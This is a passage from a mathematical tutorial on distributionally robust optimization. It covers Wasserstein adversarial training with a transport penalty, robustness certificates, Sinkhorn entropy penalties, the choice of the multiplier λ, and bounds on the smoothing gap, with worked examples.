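A large enough λ removes them if the loss is smooth. The curvature of f in any direction is at most ħ, while λ times the squared Euclidean distance has curvature 2λ. When λ > ħ/2, the difference f(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖² is strongly concave in z′, meaning it curves downward in every direction at no less than a fixed rate. It therefore has a single maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it geometrically. At λ = ħ, the difference has downward curvature between ħ and 3ħ, and each step with the best constant step size at least halves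 the distance to the maximum. Sinha and colleagues require λ ≥ ħ because they allow transport costs with half as much curvature.

Each iteration of training has three steps:

1. Draw a training point z.
2. Starting from z, run gradient ascent on f(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖² to find the perturbed point.
3. Update the model with the gradient of its loss at the perturbed point.

In the third step, we don't need to differentiate through the search. At the maximum, a small change in z′ has no first-order effect on the objective, so the gradient of the soft objective is the gradient of the loss with z′ held fixed. Sinha and colleagues prove that with exact searches the average squared gradient of the objective falls as 1/√T over T iterations, the usual rate for nonconvex stochastic gradient methods. Inexact searches add an error that depends on their accuracy. With 15 ascent steps per point, training took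 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

The method depends on smoothness. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and recommend smoother activations such as the exponential linear unit. Even with smooth activations, a network's curvature bound is hard to know, so they checked concavity at individual training points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data at their main transport penalty. At half that penalty, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. They describe the method at low penalties as a heuristic, like other forms of adversarial training. In their tests, the method matched or outperformed those other forms against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

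They also applied the idea to reinforcement learning, training a controller to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart. The implied radius changed as the controller learned, so they had no single radius at which to compare their method with other adversarial methods. When they made gravity five times stronger, the robust controller lasted an average of 398.5 out of a possible 400 steps, compared with 189.8 for the ordinary controller.

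### The certificate after training

After training, we can run the search at every training point and measure the implied radius. The average loss at the perturbed points is then the exact robust risk on the sample at that radius. For any other radius, V_λ(f) + λρ² is an upper bound. This bound holds for each λ, so we can tighten it by trying several values of λ.

The same calculation on a labelled test set bounds the average loss under any attack that moves each test point by at most ρ. This bound has no statistical error because it covers only those points, but it requires the true maximum of the inner problem. A search that stops at a lower local maximum underestimates V_λ, so the computed upper bound may be too low. If the inner problem is not concave, gradient ascent alone cannot certify the bound.

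A claim about new data needs a further term. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), every model in the class and every radius satisfy

true robust risk at ρ ≤ V_λ(f) + λρ² + ε_n(t).

For a fixed λ, the error ε_n(t) is of order 1/√n. It has two parts, each with an unspecified constant in front. The first is λ times a quantity that depends on the complexity of the class, and the second is the largest possible loss times √(t/n). For a Lipschitz class with k parameters, the first part is of order √(k/n). With 100 parameters and 10,000 points, that is 0.1 if we ignore constants. This is as large as the increase from robustness in the first row of the table, where the soft objective is 1.10 and the training loss is 1.

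They acknowledge that these bounds may be too large for security-critical use. In their plots for synthetic data and MNIST, the certificate was almost tight against the worst-case test loss near the implied radius, but the plots left out ε_n(t). They also show that the implied radius generalizes. For bounded data and smooth losses, the mean transport cost on the sample is within order √(k/n) of its value under P, up to a logarithmic factor.

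### From an error term to an exact guarantee

Azizian and colleagues describe Sinha and colleagues' error terms as non-negligible and remove them in their own result for a fixed radius. As described earlier, their proof uses the transport budget to cover the sampling error, and a formulation with a fixed transport penalty has no such budget.

We can still express the sampling error as a radius. If this error is at most e for every model, then V_λ(f) + e is at least the true risk, and e equals λρ² for ρ = √(e/λ). With e = 0.01 and λ = 11, the radius ρ is about 0.03. But adding e, like adding the constant to the training loss earlier, has no effect on which model we choose.

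The soft objective can also be an upper bound without any added constant. If the data can move freely and S is the root mean square gradient, moving each point by its gradient divided by 2λ shows that

V_λ(f) ≥ training loss + (S²/4λ)·(1 − ħ/2λ).

For S = 1, ħ = 2 and λ = 11, the increase is at least 0.0207, enough to cover a sampling error of 0.01. If S is bounded away from zero over the class, the increase still covers an error of order 1/√n when λ grows as a small enough constant multiple of √n. The argument fails for models with zero gradient at the data, such as perfect fits.

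### Choosing the price together with the model

We can solve the fixed-radius problem itself by minimizing λρ^p + V_λ(f) over both f and λ. The derivative with respect to λ is ρ^p minus the average p-th power of the distance the adversary moves the data. A gradient step therefore raises λ when that average exceeds ρ^p and lowers λ when it falls below. This step requires only the distances that the search already computes.

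Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this joint problem for convex losses of linear models with squared transport costs. They point out that Sinha and colleagues hold λ at a large fixed value, and suggest scaling it like 1/ρ instead. In the regression example, the best λ is ‖β‖² + √M·‖β‖/ρ. With M = 1, reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the best λ from 11 to 21 for the first model in the table and from 16.1 to 30.3 for the second. Under smoothness conditions, Blanchet and colleagues show that the best λ lies between two multiples of ‖β‖/ρ.

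For a linear model, the direction of the worst move is known in advance, so the search for each point is one-dimensional. After rescaling λ, the joint objective is provably strongly convex near its minimum for small radii, even in some problems where the ordinary training loss is not. Stochastic gradient descent then needs on the order of 1/η iterations to come within η of the minimum, whereas a merely convex problem can need 1/η². The conditions for this result exclude models that fit every training point perfectly.

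For general losses, we need limits on λ. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, shows that the optimal λ is at least the growth rate of the loss and at most (v − l)/ρ^p, where v is any value the joint objective attains and l is a lower bound on the training loss. In the first row of the table, v = 1.21 and l = 0 give an upper limit of 121. A bounded loss on an unbounded space has growth rate zero, so the lower limit is zero. The optimal λ can then fall below ħ/2, where gradient ascent may miss the worst perturbation. Le replaces the search for that perturbation with a smooth average over random draws, and soft-constrained Sinkhorn methods combine similar smoothing with a fixed λ.

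The learned transport penalty, λ, also shows whether the radius still restricts the adversary. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) optimizes λ along with the design of a mechanical structure under uncertain loads. At radius parameters of 1 and 5, λ quickly fell to zero because the limit on transport no longer restricted the adversary, whereas a fixed positive penalty would have kept restricting it.

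Other work fixes the penalty coefficient λ during optimization and tunes it afterwards. In linear quadratic control, *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) solves the penalized problem, then chooses the λ that gives the lowest upper bound on the worst-case cost. Some deep learning methods still start from the fixed-λ relaxation, including the one in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025).

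## Entropy penalties on the transport plan

Whether the radius or the penalty coefficient λ is fixed, robust training must find the point z′ that maximizes f(z′) − λd(zᵢ, z′)^p for each training point zᵢ. An entropy penalty replaces this search with an average over random perturbations. It also introduces a bias, because the adversary's penalty is now smallest at a blurred copy of the training data instead of at the data themselves.

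### A hard search that ends at a few points

The search can fail when the function has several peaks. Suppose a training point is at 0, λ = 1 and p = 2, and the loss is zero except for two narrow peaks, one of height 1 at 0.5 and one of height 3 at −1. Subtracting the transport cost reduces these heights to 0.75 and 2. Gradient ascent that starts on the slope of the nearer peak stops at that peak and misses more than half of the possible gain.

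*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the four cases in which the exact search is known to be tractable: a finite data space, a loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, a generalized linear model on the whole space, and a loss that becomes strongly concave once we subtract the transport cost. In other problems, we could use a grid to make the data space finite, but a grid with 100 values per coordinate in ten dimensions has 10^20 points.

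The search's solution is also highly concentrated. At the best λ, the adversary sends all the mass at zᵢ to maximizers of the function, often to a single point. It never needs to split the mass of more than one training point, so if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most n + 1 points. Kuhn and colleagues trace this bound to Wozabal's earlier limit of n + 3, and show that n points are enough if the loss is concave and the space is bounded.

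An example in the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues shows why the extra point can be necessary. The only data point is 0, no data can exceed 2, and the loss is max(0, z − 1). With a W₁ radius of 0.5, moving the whole point by 0.5 leaves the loss at 0, but moving a quarter of its mass to 2 raises the average loss to 0.25.

Real data often have a continuous distribution, so Wang and colleagues worry that the robust problem, whose worst case is discrete, protects against the wrong distributions. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) argue in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* that this can make decisions too conservative. But discreteness alone does not inflate the robust risk. If the loss is continuous, we can replace each point of the worst case with a very narrow continuous distribution and barely change the transport cost or average loss. To lower the robust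 risk, we have to penalize the adversary for concentrating the mass.

### What the entropy penalty charges for

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π | π₀) is the average, under π, of the logarithm of the density of π relative to the reference plan π₀. Both plans start from P_n, so the divergence is an average over training points, where each term compares where π and π₀ send that point.

Suppose the data are one-dimensional and the reference plan adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the adversary moves a point by m and gives it a Gaussian spread with standard deviation w, the divergence is

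log(σ/w) + (m² + w²)/(2σ²) − ½.

Halving a narrow spread adds about log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the divergence, which is infinite for a single destination. The term m²/(2σ²) penalizes distance, so a Gaussian reference also acts as a transport penalty.

### Why the reference must come first

Entropic transport usually penalizes the relative entropy of the plan with respect to the product of its two marginals. Here, that product would change with the adversary's choice of Q. With a single training point, the only plan from that point to Q is the product, so the penalty would be zero for every Q. With n training points, the penalty would never exceed log n, so the adversary could still send each point to a single destination.

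We therefore have to fix the reference before the adversary chooses Q. Wang and colleagues use the product of P_n and a fixed measure ν, which is the same for every training point. They suggest a ν that is easy to sample and gives P a density. It could be a Gaussian or the Lebesgue measure (ordinary length or volume) for continuous data, or a measure that gives every value equal weight for discrete data. Azizian and colleagues instead center a separate distribution on each training point. They point out in their 2023 paper that the choice of reference "is not neutral", because it biases the robust objective.

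### Three places for the penalty

Wang and colleagues put the penalty in the constraint. They measure how far Q is from P_n by the Sinkhorn distance,

min over plans π from P_n to Q of { E_π[d(z, z′)^p] + τ KL(π | π₀) },

and take the worst case over every Q for which this is at most ρ^p. The name comes from the mathematician Sinkhorn, who analyzed the convergence of the standard algorithm for computing it. It is not a true distance, since the Sinkhorn distance from P_n to itself is generally not zero.

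The 2023 paper by Azizian and colleagues puts the penalty in the objective, and their 2022 paper allows it in both places.

| Penalty in | The adversary maximizes | Subject to | Smoothing factor in the dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | E_π[f(z′)] | E_π[d^p] + τ KL ≤ ρ^p | λτ |
| Objective | E_π[f(z′)] − ε KL | E_π[d^p] ≤ ρ^p | ε |
| Both | E_π[f(z′)] − ε KL | E_π[d^p] + τ KL ≤ ρ^p | ε + λτ |

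With the penalty only in the constraint, the optimal value is still the largest average loss over a set of distributions, and the set does not depend on the loss, so multiplying the loss by 10 leaves the worst-case distribution unchanged. With the penalty in the objective, ε has the same units as the loss, so the same change makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the loss.

### The common dual

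Let s = ε + λτ. When we move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, the adversary maximizes

λρ^p + E_π[f(z′) − λd(z, z′)^p] − s KL(π | π₀).

The divergence is an average over training points, so we can again treat each point separately. For a training point zᵢ, let g(z′) = f(z′) − λd(zᵢ, z′)^p, and let r be the distribution that the reference plan sends zᵢ to. We need the distribution q that maximizes E_q[g] − s KL(q | r).

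Let q* be the distribution whose density relative to r is e^(g/s) / E_r[e^(g/s)]. Taking logarithms gives

g = s log(dq*/dr) + s log E_r[e^(g/s)],

and therefore

E_q[g] − s KL(q | r) = s log E_r[e^(g/s)] − s KL(q | q*).

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The best choice is therefore q*, and the maximum is s log E_r[e^(g/s)]. Averaging over the training points and minimizing over λ gives the dual,

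inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + (ε + λτ)·(1/n) Σᵢ log E_{z′∼π₀(·|zᵢ)}[ exp( (f(z′) − λd(zᵢ, z′)^p)/(ε + λτ) ) ] }.

The earlier concavity argument for the Wasserstein dual also justifies exchanging the maximum over plans with the minimum over λ, because the divergence of a mixture of two plans is at most the weighted average of their divergences. The formula therefore holds if some plan with finite divergence satisfies the constraint with strict inequality.

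Azizian and colleagues prove the formula for continuous losses on a compact convex space, as a special case of a duality theorem for any convex penalty. Wang and colleagues put the penalty only in the constraint and require neither compactness nor continuity. Blanchet and Kang had already used a formula of this type for computation, but did not derive it from an entropy penalty.

The logarithm of the average exponential is a soft maximum. Suppose g takes the values 0 and 1 with equal probability under the reference. The soft maximum is then about 0.93 for s = 0.1, 0.62 for s = 1 and 0.51 for s = 10. It moves from the maximum towards the average as s grows. A learner can estimate the average exponential by drawing perturbations at random, without finding the best one.

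When the entropy penalty appears only in the constraint, the smoothing factor λτ depends on the radius. The multiplier λ usually grows as the radius shrinks, so a fixed τ smooths most at small radii. At large radii, λ approaches zero and the soft maximum approaches a hard maximum.

### The worst-case distribution

The derivation also gives the worst-case distribution. If λ is the optimal multiplier and s > 0, the adversary spreads each training point zᵢ over destinations with density, relative to the reference, proportional to

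exp( (f(z′) − λd(zᵢ, z′)^p)/s ).

The worst-case distribution is the average of these n distributions. It puts mass wherever the reference does, but gives more weight to destinations where the loss is high relative to the transport cost. With s = 0.01, an advantage of 0.05 multiplies the density by e⁵, or about 148. As s shrinks, the mass collects around the maximizers of the original search. In an example that Wang and colleagues plotted, the points of the Wasserstein worst case lined up with the peaks of the continuous one.

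For the linear loss f(z) = az, squared distance and a Gaussian reference, the worst case shifts the Gaussian around each data point by a/(2λ + s/σ²). Without the entropy penalty, each point shifts by a/(2λ). The extra s/σ² appears because the entropy penalty, taken relative to a Gaussian, also penalizes distance.

Wang (2025) points out in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that methods based on the dual give the worst-case distribution only indirectly. The paper's sampling algorithms produce this distribution along with the trained model, which is useful for generating stress tests.

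### A center that is not the data

The transport cost and the penalty in the constraint combine into a single divergence. Let π₁ be the plan we get by multiplying the reference density by e^(−d^p/τ) at each training point and rescaling it to total mass 1. Then

E_π[d^p] + τ KL(π | π₀) = τ KL(π | π₁) + b,

where b depends on the data, τ and the reference, but not on π. The constraint becomes τ KL(π | π₁) ≤ ρ^p − b. If ρ^p is less than b, no plan satisfies it. If they are equal, the only possible plan is π₁, which blurs every training point. A Sinkhorn ball is therefore centered on a blurred copy of the data.

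With squared distance and ν equal to the Lebesgue measure, π₁ adds Gaussian noise of variance τ/2 to each coordinate. The center is then a kernel density estimate, a standard way of smoothing a sample into a continuous distribution. Wang and colleagues note that the amount of smoothing that works best for estimating a density may not work best for robust training.

When the penalty is in the objective, the plan with the smallest penalty is π₀, because its divergence is zero. For f(z) = z² and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average loss under this plan is the training loss plus σ², because E[(z + noise)²] = z² + σ².

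Suppose all the training data are at 0, so the training loss is zero, and let σ = 0.1. We compare a penalty of ε = 0.01 in the objective with one of τ = 0.02 in the constraint.

| Radius ρ | Robust risk without entropy | Penalty in the objective | Penalty in the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.0180 | no possible plan |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0319 | 0.0306 |

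At radius 0.01, the reference noise is ten times wider than the radius allows. When the penalty is in the objective, the adversary must narrow the noise to stay within the allowed distance, and the penalty for doing so makes the objective negative even though the loss is never negative. When the penalty is in the constraint, no plan is feasible until the radius reaches about 0.083. At that radius, the only feasible distribution is a Gaussian with variance 0.005, so the smallest robust risk is 0.005 rather than the training loss of 0. At radius 0.1, the reference plan uses exactly the allowed squared distance, and all three values agree.

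The width σ must therefore be small compared with the radius ρ. The approximation theorem in Azizian and colleagues (2022) requires the reference plan to have an average transport cost below ρ^p. For Gaussian noise in d dimensions and squared distance, this means σ < ρ/√d, ignoring the edges of the data space. With 100 inputs and a radius of 0.01, σ must be below 0.001. Azizian and colleagues (2023) keep both σ and ε proportional to ρ. When the data do not shift, their guarantee for the entropic objective does not cover the true risk. It covers the smoothed risk, which is the average loss after the reference plan perturbs each point drawn from P.

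If σ shrinks in proportion to ρ, the blur usually has little effect on a smooth loss, because it changes the average loss by order ρ², whereas robustness raises it by about ρ times the root mean square gradient. The blur raises the average where the loss is convex and lowers it where the loss is concave. It matters most when the gradient at the data is zero, as it is for models that fit the sample perfectly.

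In that case the blur can be useful. In linear regression with squared loss and noise of variance τ/2 added to each input, the average loss is M + (τ/2)‖θ‖², where M is the training loss. This is ridge regression, so the blur distinguishes between perfect fits that a gradient penalty treats as equal. Wang and colleagues derive the full Sinkhorn objective for this problem. With squared distance and the outputs fixed, it is

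inf over λ > ‖θ‖² of { λ(ρ² − b) + λM/(λ − ‖θ‖²) − (λτ/2) log(1 − ‖θ‖²/λ) }.

The first two terms are the Wasserstein dual with the remaining budget, ρ² − b, in place of ρ². The last term comes from the blur, and for large λ it is close to the ridge penalty (τ/2)‖θ‖². For a linear loss ⟨a, z⟩, the blur does not change the average, and the Sinkhorn risk is the training loss plus ‖a‖√(ρ² − b).

In *Entropy-Regularized Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, Dapogny, Iutzeler and colleagues (2022) found the effect of the shifted center in engineering designs. They optimized a bridge and a cantilever beam, each with one observed load. At radius zero, they expected the beam to become a straight bar carrying the horizontal load, but their method returned a different design. No plan satisfies the constraint at that radius, because the reference rules out leaving the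 load unchanged. They also note that the duality formula may not hold there.

### When the penalty outweighs the data

Cescon and colleagues prove that, for a reference made from a common probability distribution ν, a Sinkhorn ball lies inside the transport ball of the same radius and shrinks as τ grows. In the limit, the Sinkhorn ball contains only ν if the budget is large enough for the product plan to reach ν, and is empty otherwise.

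In their example, the loss is ‖z‖², the data points are (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), and ν is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. The Wasserstein worst case has two points, while the Sinkhorn worst case is continuous and moves towards ν as τ grows. The product plan has an average squared distance of 2.625, so the limiting set is empty for any radius below about 1.62. For a larger radius, the limiting risk is 2, the average loss under ν, regardless of the training data.

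When the reference is instead centered on each training point, π₁ approaches π₀ as τ grows, so the center becomes the data with noise of standard deviation σ. Choosing between these references therefore means choosing between a prior distribution for new data and a model of how each observation might vary.

Subtracting b from the Sinkhorn distance makes its minimum zero, so the ball is nonempty even at radius zero. The minimum is still at the blurred copy, because subtracting a constant does not move it. *Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) uses this normalized distance to generate unusual examples for testing models.

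### Moving the center back to the data

Another proposal corrects the center itself. Guo (2026), in *Forward Tangent-Centered Sinkhorn DRO*, considers data that can take only m known values. Let pᵢ be the nominal probability of value i, and let C_ji be the cost of moving from i to j. Here p is a vector of positive probabilities, not the exponent of the distance. For another distribution q, the entropic transport cost is

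F(q) = min over plans Π from p to q of { Σ C_ji Π_ji + τ Σ Π_ji (log Π_ji − 1) },

where both sums run over all pairs of values. If every move is free, F(q) equals τ Σ q_j log q_j plus a constant, which is smallest when q is uniform, regardless of p.

Guo subtracts the tangent to F at p:

D(q) = F(q) − F(p) − ⟨∇F(p), q − p⟩.

A strictly convex function lies above its tangent everywhere except at the point of contact, so D is zero at p and positive elsewhere. Guo proves that subtracting the tangent is the only linear correction that moves the minimum to p, apart from adding the same number to every coordinate of the gradient, which doesn't change D on probability vectors.

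The corrected quantity is also a relative entropy between two plans. The optimal plan from p to q has entries exp((u_j + v_i − C_ji)/τ), where the numbers u and v enforce the two end distributions. Let ū and v̄ be the corresponding numbers for the optimal plan from p to itself. Then F(q) = ⟨u, q⟩ + ⟨v, p⟩ − τ, and ū is the gradient of F at p. Subtracting the tangent gives

D(q) = ⟨u − ū, q⟩ + ⟨v − v̄, p⟩ = τ KL(Π^q | Π^p),

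where Π^q and Π^p are the optimal plans from p to q and from p to itself. Amari and colleagues had already recorded this plan divergence for symmetric costs in 2018. Guo identifies it as the tangent correction and develops it for robust optimization.

In Guo's example, the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, the cost is squared distance, and p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). At temperature τ = 20, the uncorrected center is about (0.348, 0.344, 0.309), and the absolute differences from p add up to 0.704. The average of the loss f(z) = z rises from 0.40 under p to about 0.96 at this center. At τ = 0.05, the absolute differences add up to only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The corrected center is exactly p at every temperature.

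The correction replaces C_ji with C_ji − ū_j, and the dual of the robust problem still has a single multiplier and a logarithm of summed exponentials. In another example, p = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and the losses are 0.10, 1.20 and −0.40, so the average loss is 0.355. With τ = 0.7 and a limit of 0.12 on D, the worst-case probabilities are about (0.396, 0.542, 0.063), and the average loss rises to 0.665.

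For symmetric costs that are zero when nothing moves, D approaches the ordinary transport cost as τ goes to zero. As τ grows, D/τ approaches KL(q | p). If the limit on D is fixed, the ambiguity set shrinks to p as τ grows, because D is at least τ KL(q | p). To keep the set useful when τ is large, the limit has to grow in proportion to τ.

The same inequality restricts where the method applies. If the training points are the only possible values, the adversary can reweight the sample but cannot move data to new values. The Wasserstein ball then loses a main advantage over a Kullback-Leibler ball. To include values absent from the sample, Guo adds a small positive count to every value.

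Guo states that the results assume a known finite set of values and a fixed cost, and do not cover sampling from a continuous space. With m values, each evaluation of the dual takes on the order of m² operations. In simulations with five values, a ball whose radius was set by a large-sample approximation to target 95% coverage contained the true distribution in 93.6% to 95.7% of trials. The conditions for the finite-sample bound did not hold at any tested sample size, from 50 to 500. Guo did not test whether recentering improves performance on a downstream task.

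### Symmetric Sinkhorn divergences

Another correction subtracts the cost of transporting each distribution to itself. If OT_τ(P, Q) is the entropic transport cost with the product of P and Q as the reference, the symmetric Sinkhorn divergence is

S_τ(P, Q) = OT_τ(P, Q) − ½ OT_τ(P, P) − ½ OT_τ(Q, Q).

It is zero when P = Q and, for squared Euclidean distance on a bounded set, never negative. But the reference and the last term both change with Q, so the robust problem no longer splits into a separate calculation for each training point. Guo finds that it generally lacks the simple dual and recommends it for comparing two samples, where neither distribution has a special role.

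This correction can also make the penalty for spreading the data too small. With squared distance, S_τ approaches the squared distance between the two means as τ grows. If all the data are at 0 and the loss is z², an adversary in this limit can raise the loss without any penalty by spreading the mass symmetrically around 0.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) uses the symmetric divergence when the nominal distribution comes from a generative model. The method needs only samples from that model and restricts the adversary to distributions that a chosen family of generators can produce. For nonlinear generators, the adversary's problem is generally not concave. The method alternates gradient steps on the generator and the multiplier, generally to find an approximate stationary point rather than a certified worst case.

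## How fast the entropic objective approaches the worst case

The gap between the entropic objective and the robust risk shrinks almost in proportion to the penalty, but the proportionality factor grows with the dimension of the data. A smaller penalty makes the objective harder to estimate from random draws.

### A bound on the gap

Let β = ε + λτ be the smoothing factor in the entropic dual, so β is now a number and not a vector of regression weights. In their 2022 paper, Azizian and colleagues prove that as ε and τ go to zero,

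0 ≤ R_ρ(f) − entropic objective ≤ O( d·β log(1/β) ),

where d is the dimension of the data. The best λ is not known in advance, so the theorem uses an upper bound in its place:

λ̄ = 2 sup|f| / (ρ^p − average transport cost of the reference plan).

The data space must be compact and convex with a nonempty interior, and the loss must be Lipschitz. The transport cost is the p-th power of a norm. From a training point z, the reference plan reaches z′ with density proportional to

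exp( −‖z − z′‖^p / (2^(p−1) σ^p) ),

cut off at the edge of the data space. With the Euclidean norm this is Gaussian noise for p = 2 and Laplace noise for p = 1. The noise must cost less than ρ^p on average, and λ̄ grows without limit as it uses up that budget.

The bound λ̄ can be far too large. Suppose p = 2, the losses lie between −1 and 1, the radius is 0.1, and the noise uses half the squared budget. Then λ̄ is 400, but the best multiplier for a linear loss with slope 1 is only 5 in the problem without entropy.

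The proof starts from the adversary's plan without the entropy penalty, which sends each training point to a single destination. That plan has infinite divergence, so the proof spreads the mass over a ball of radius Δ around the destination. If the loss minus the transport penalty changes by at most L per unit of distance, spreading the mass lowers that difference by at most LΔ. The ball holds a share of the reference of order Δ^d, so the entropy penalty is about βd log(1/Δ) plus a multiple of β. The sum of this reduction and the entropy penalty is smallest at Δ = βd/L, where its main part is βd(1 + log(L/(βd))).

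A Gaussian reference adds further error because it also penalizes distance. With p = 2 and the penalty in the objective, the paper's explicit bound contains the term ερ²/σ², which is larger than dε under the earlier limit on σ of about ρ/√d. Narrower noise leaves the adversary more of the budget but increases the penalty for using it.

### The gap at a quadratic peak

We can calculate the gap directly for one training point and a fixed λ. Let g(z′) be the loss at z′ minus λ times the transport cost. Suppose g has its maximum, 0, at a point m and equals −c‖z′ − m‖² nearby, and suppose the reference has density a around m. For small β,

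E[e^(g/β)] ≈ a ∫ e^(−c‖u‖²/β) du = a(πβ/c)^(d/2).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the soft maximum,

−(d/2)·β log(1/β) + β( log a + (d/2) log(π/c) ).

The true maximum is 0, so the leading part of the gap is (d/2)·β|log β|. For a reference that is uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d, with c = 1 and m at the center, the gaps are:

| β | β\|log β\| | Gap in one dimension | Gap in ten dimensions |
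|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.127 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |

Cutting β by a factor of ten reduces the gap only five- to sevenfold. Whether a gap counts as small depends on the radius ρ, because robustness raises the training loss by only about ρ times the root mean square gradient. With ρ = 0.01 and a root mean square gradient of 1, that increase is about 0.01, less than a third of the ten-dimensional gap at β = 0.001.

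The gap affects the ranking of models less than the value of the objective. For fixed β, the leading term of the gap is the same for every model with a single quadratic peak, and the curvature c enters only through a term of order β. Raising c from 1 to 4 increases the ten-dimensional gap at β = 0.01 from 0.24 to 0.31, so the entropic objective understates the risk of sharply peaked losses somewhat more. The whole gap still matters for an upper bound on the true risk.

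Le derives the same rate without computing the integral. Let w be the probability that the reference distribution assigns to destinations where g is within β of its maximum. These destinations alone make the average exponential at least w·e^((max g − β)/β), so the gap is at most β + β log(1/w). If g falls from its peak like the q-th power of distance, w is of order β^(d/q) and the leading term of this bound is (d/q)·β log(1/β). The factor d/q is d/2 for a quadratic peak and d for a cone-shaped peak, which a Lipschitz loss can have. The theorem of Azizian and colleagues also has the factor d.

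Le's bound applies to squared distance on an unbounded space when the loss is smooth in the data. It holds for all parameters in a compact set and all λ in a bounded interval that excludes zero.

### Gradients near a kink

The robust objective can have a kink where two destinations tie for best, because a small change in the model can then switch the adversary from one to the other. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the adversary chooses between two destinations where g equals θ and −θ. The maximum is |θ|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at θ = 0. If the reference gives both destinations equal weight, the soft maximum is β log cosh(θ/β), with slope tanh(θ/β).

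At any fixed nonzero θ, this slope approaches −1 or 1 as β shrinks. But for every β, it passes continuously through all the values between them, so there are always points near zero where it is wrong by almost 1.

Le therefore compares the graphs of the slopes. The Clarke subdifferential at θ is the set of all limits of slopes at points approaching θ, together with all averages of those limits. For |θ|, it is −1 to the left of zero, 1 to the right, and the whole interval [−1, 1] at zero. At β = 0.01, every point on the graph of tanh(θ/β) is within about 0.022 of the graph of this subdifferential.

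Le proves that the same kind of closeness holds for the robust objective. For any tolerance, there is a β below which every smoothed gradient is within that tolerance of a subgradient of the original objective at some point within the same tolerance. The smoothed gradient is the average loss gradient under the entropic worst case, which concentrates on the destinations where g is largest as β shrinks. If a share w of the reference lies where g is within η of its maximum, the entropic worst case puts at most e^(−η/β)/w of its mass where g is 2η or more below the maximum.

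Le corrects an earlier claim, reporting that Piat, Fadili, Jurie and Da Veiga state a uniform bound on the gradient error, which cannot hold in general when the limit has kinks. Le notes that their proof shows only pointwise convergence.

The difference matters for training because the critical points of the smoothed objective move as β changes. Since the parameter set is compact, any sequence of these critical points with β going to zero has a convergent subsequence. The smoothed gradient is zero at each of them, so nearby points have subgradients of the original objective that tend to zero. The graph of the subdifferential is closed, so the limit is a critical point of the original objective. The same argument applies at the boundary of the parameter set once the constraint is included. For a small enough fixed β, every critical point of the smoothed problem is therefore close to one of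 the original problem.

The converse can fail when the robust objective is flat across a set of models, because even a slight tilt from the smoothing can leave only one critical point among them.

Le also gives a rate when the loss is weakly convex in the parameters, meaning that adding a multiple of their squared norm makes it convex. The distance between the two graphs is then of order √(β|log β|). Ignoring constants, this is 0.083 at β = 0.001, compared with 0.0069 for the values.

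### Keeping λ away from zero

Le's results require λ to stay above some λ_min > 0. On an unbounded space, the loss of every model in the class must also grow more slowly than λ_min times the transport cost. The restriction on λ preserves the original minimum only if the best model's multiplier is at least λ_min.

Le warns that the two requirements may conflict. In linear regression with squared distance, for example, the best λ for a model that fits the sample perfectly equals the growth rate of its loss, so any λ_min strictly above that rate also exceeds the best λ. On a compact space, the growth of the loss is not a problem, and the earlier lower bounds on λ apply.

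### Shrinking the penalty during training

A learner can also reduce β gradually. Le analyzes stochastic gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√k and β proportional to 1/k at iteration k. For convex losses, the expected robust objective at a randomly chosen iterate is within

O( log N/√N + b )

of its minimum after N iterations, where b is the permitted sampling error. Ignoring constants, log N/√N is 0.09 after 10,000 iterations and 0.014 after a million. The logarithm comes from the step sizes. The smoothing contributes only a term of order 1/√N, because β shrinks quickly enough. For weakly convex losses, the same rate applies to a measure of how far the iterate is from a critical point.

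The error b does not shrink as training continues. Each iteration needs enough fresh draws from the reference to keep the sampling error below b, and a smaller β generally requires more draws. Le proves that a sufficient number exists but gives no practical rule for finding it.

### The bias of a logarithm

To estimate the soft maximum, a learner draws m perturbations of a training point from the reference plan, averages e^(g/β), takes the logarithm and multiplies by β. The average is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the estimate is too low on average. In the earlier example where g is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the soft maximum at β = 0.1 is 0.93, but the expected estimate is 0.50 with one draw, 0.72 with two and 0.87 with four. The entropy bias also lowers the objective, so a sampled objective is even less reliable as an upper bound than the exact one.

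Wang and colleagues address the bias for the version with the penalty in the constraint. They fix λ and draw perturbations from the blurred copy of the data at the center of the Sinkhorn ball. With m draws, the bias is of order 1/m. To solve the problem to accuracy δ, a straightforward method needs about 1/δ² steps with about 1/δ draws each, or about 1/δ³ draws in total.

Their improved method varies the number of draws at random:

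1. Choose a level ℓ between 0 and L with probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and make 2^ℓ draws.
2. Compute the gradient from all the draws. If ℓ > 0, subtract the average of the gradients computed from each half of the draws separately.
3. Divide the result by the probability of choosing ℓ.

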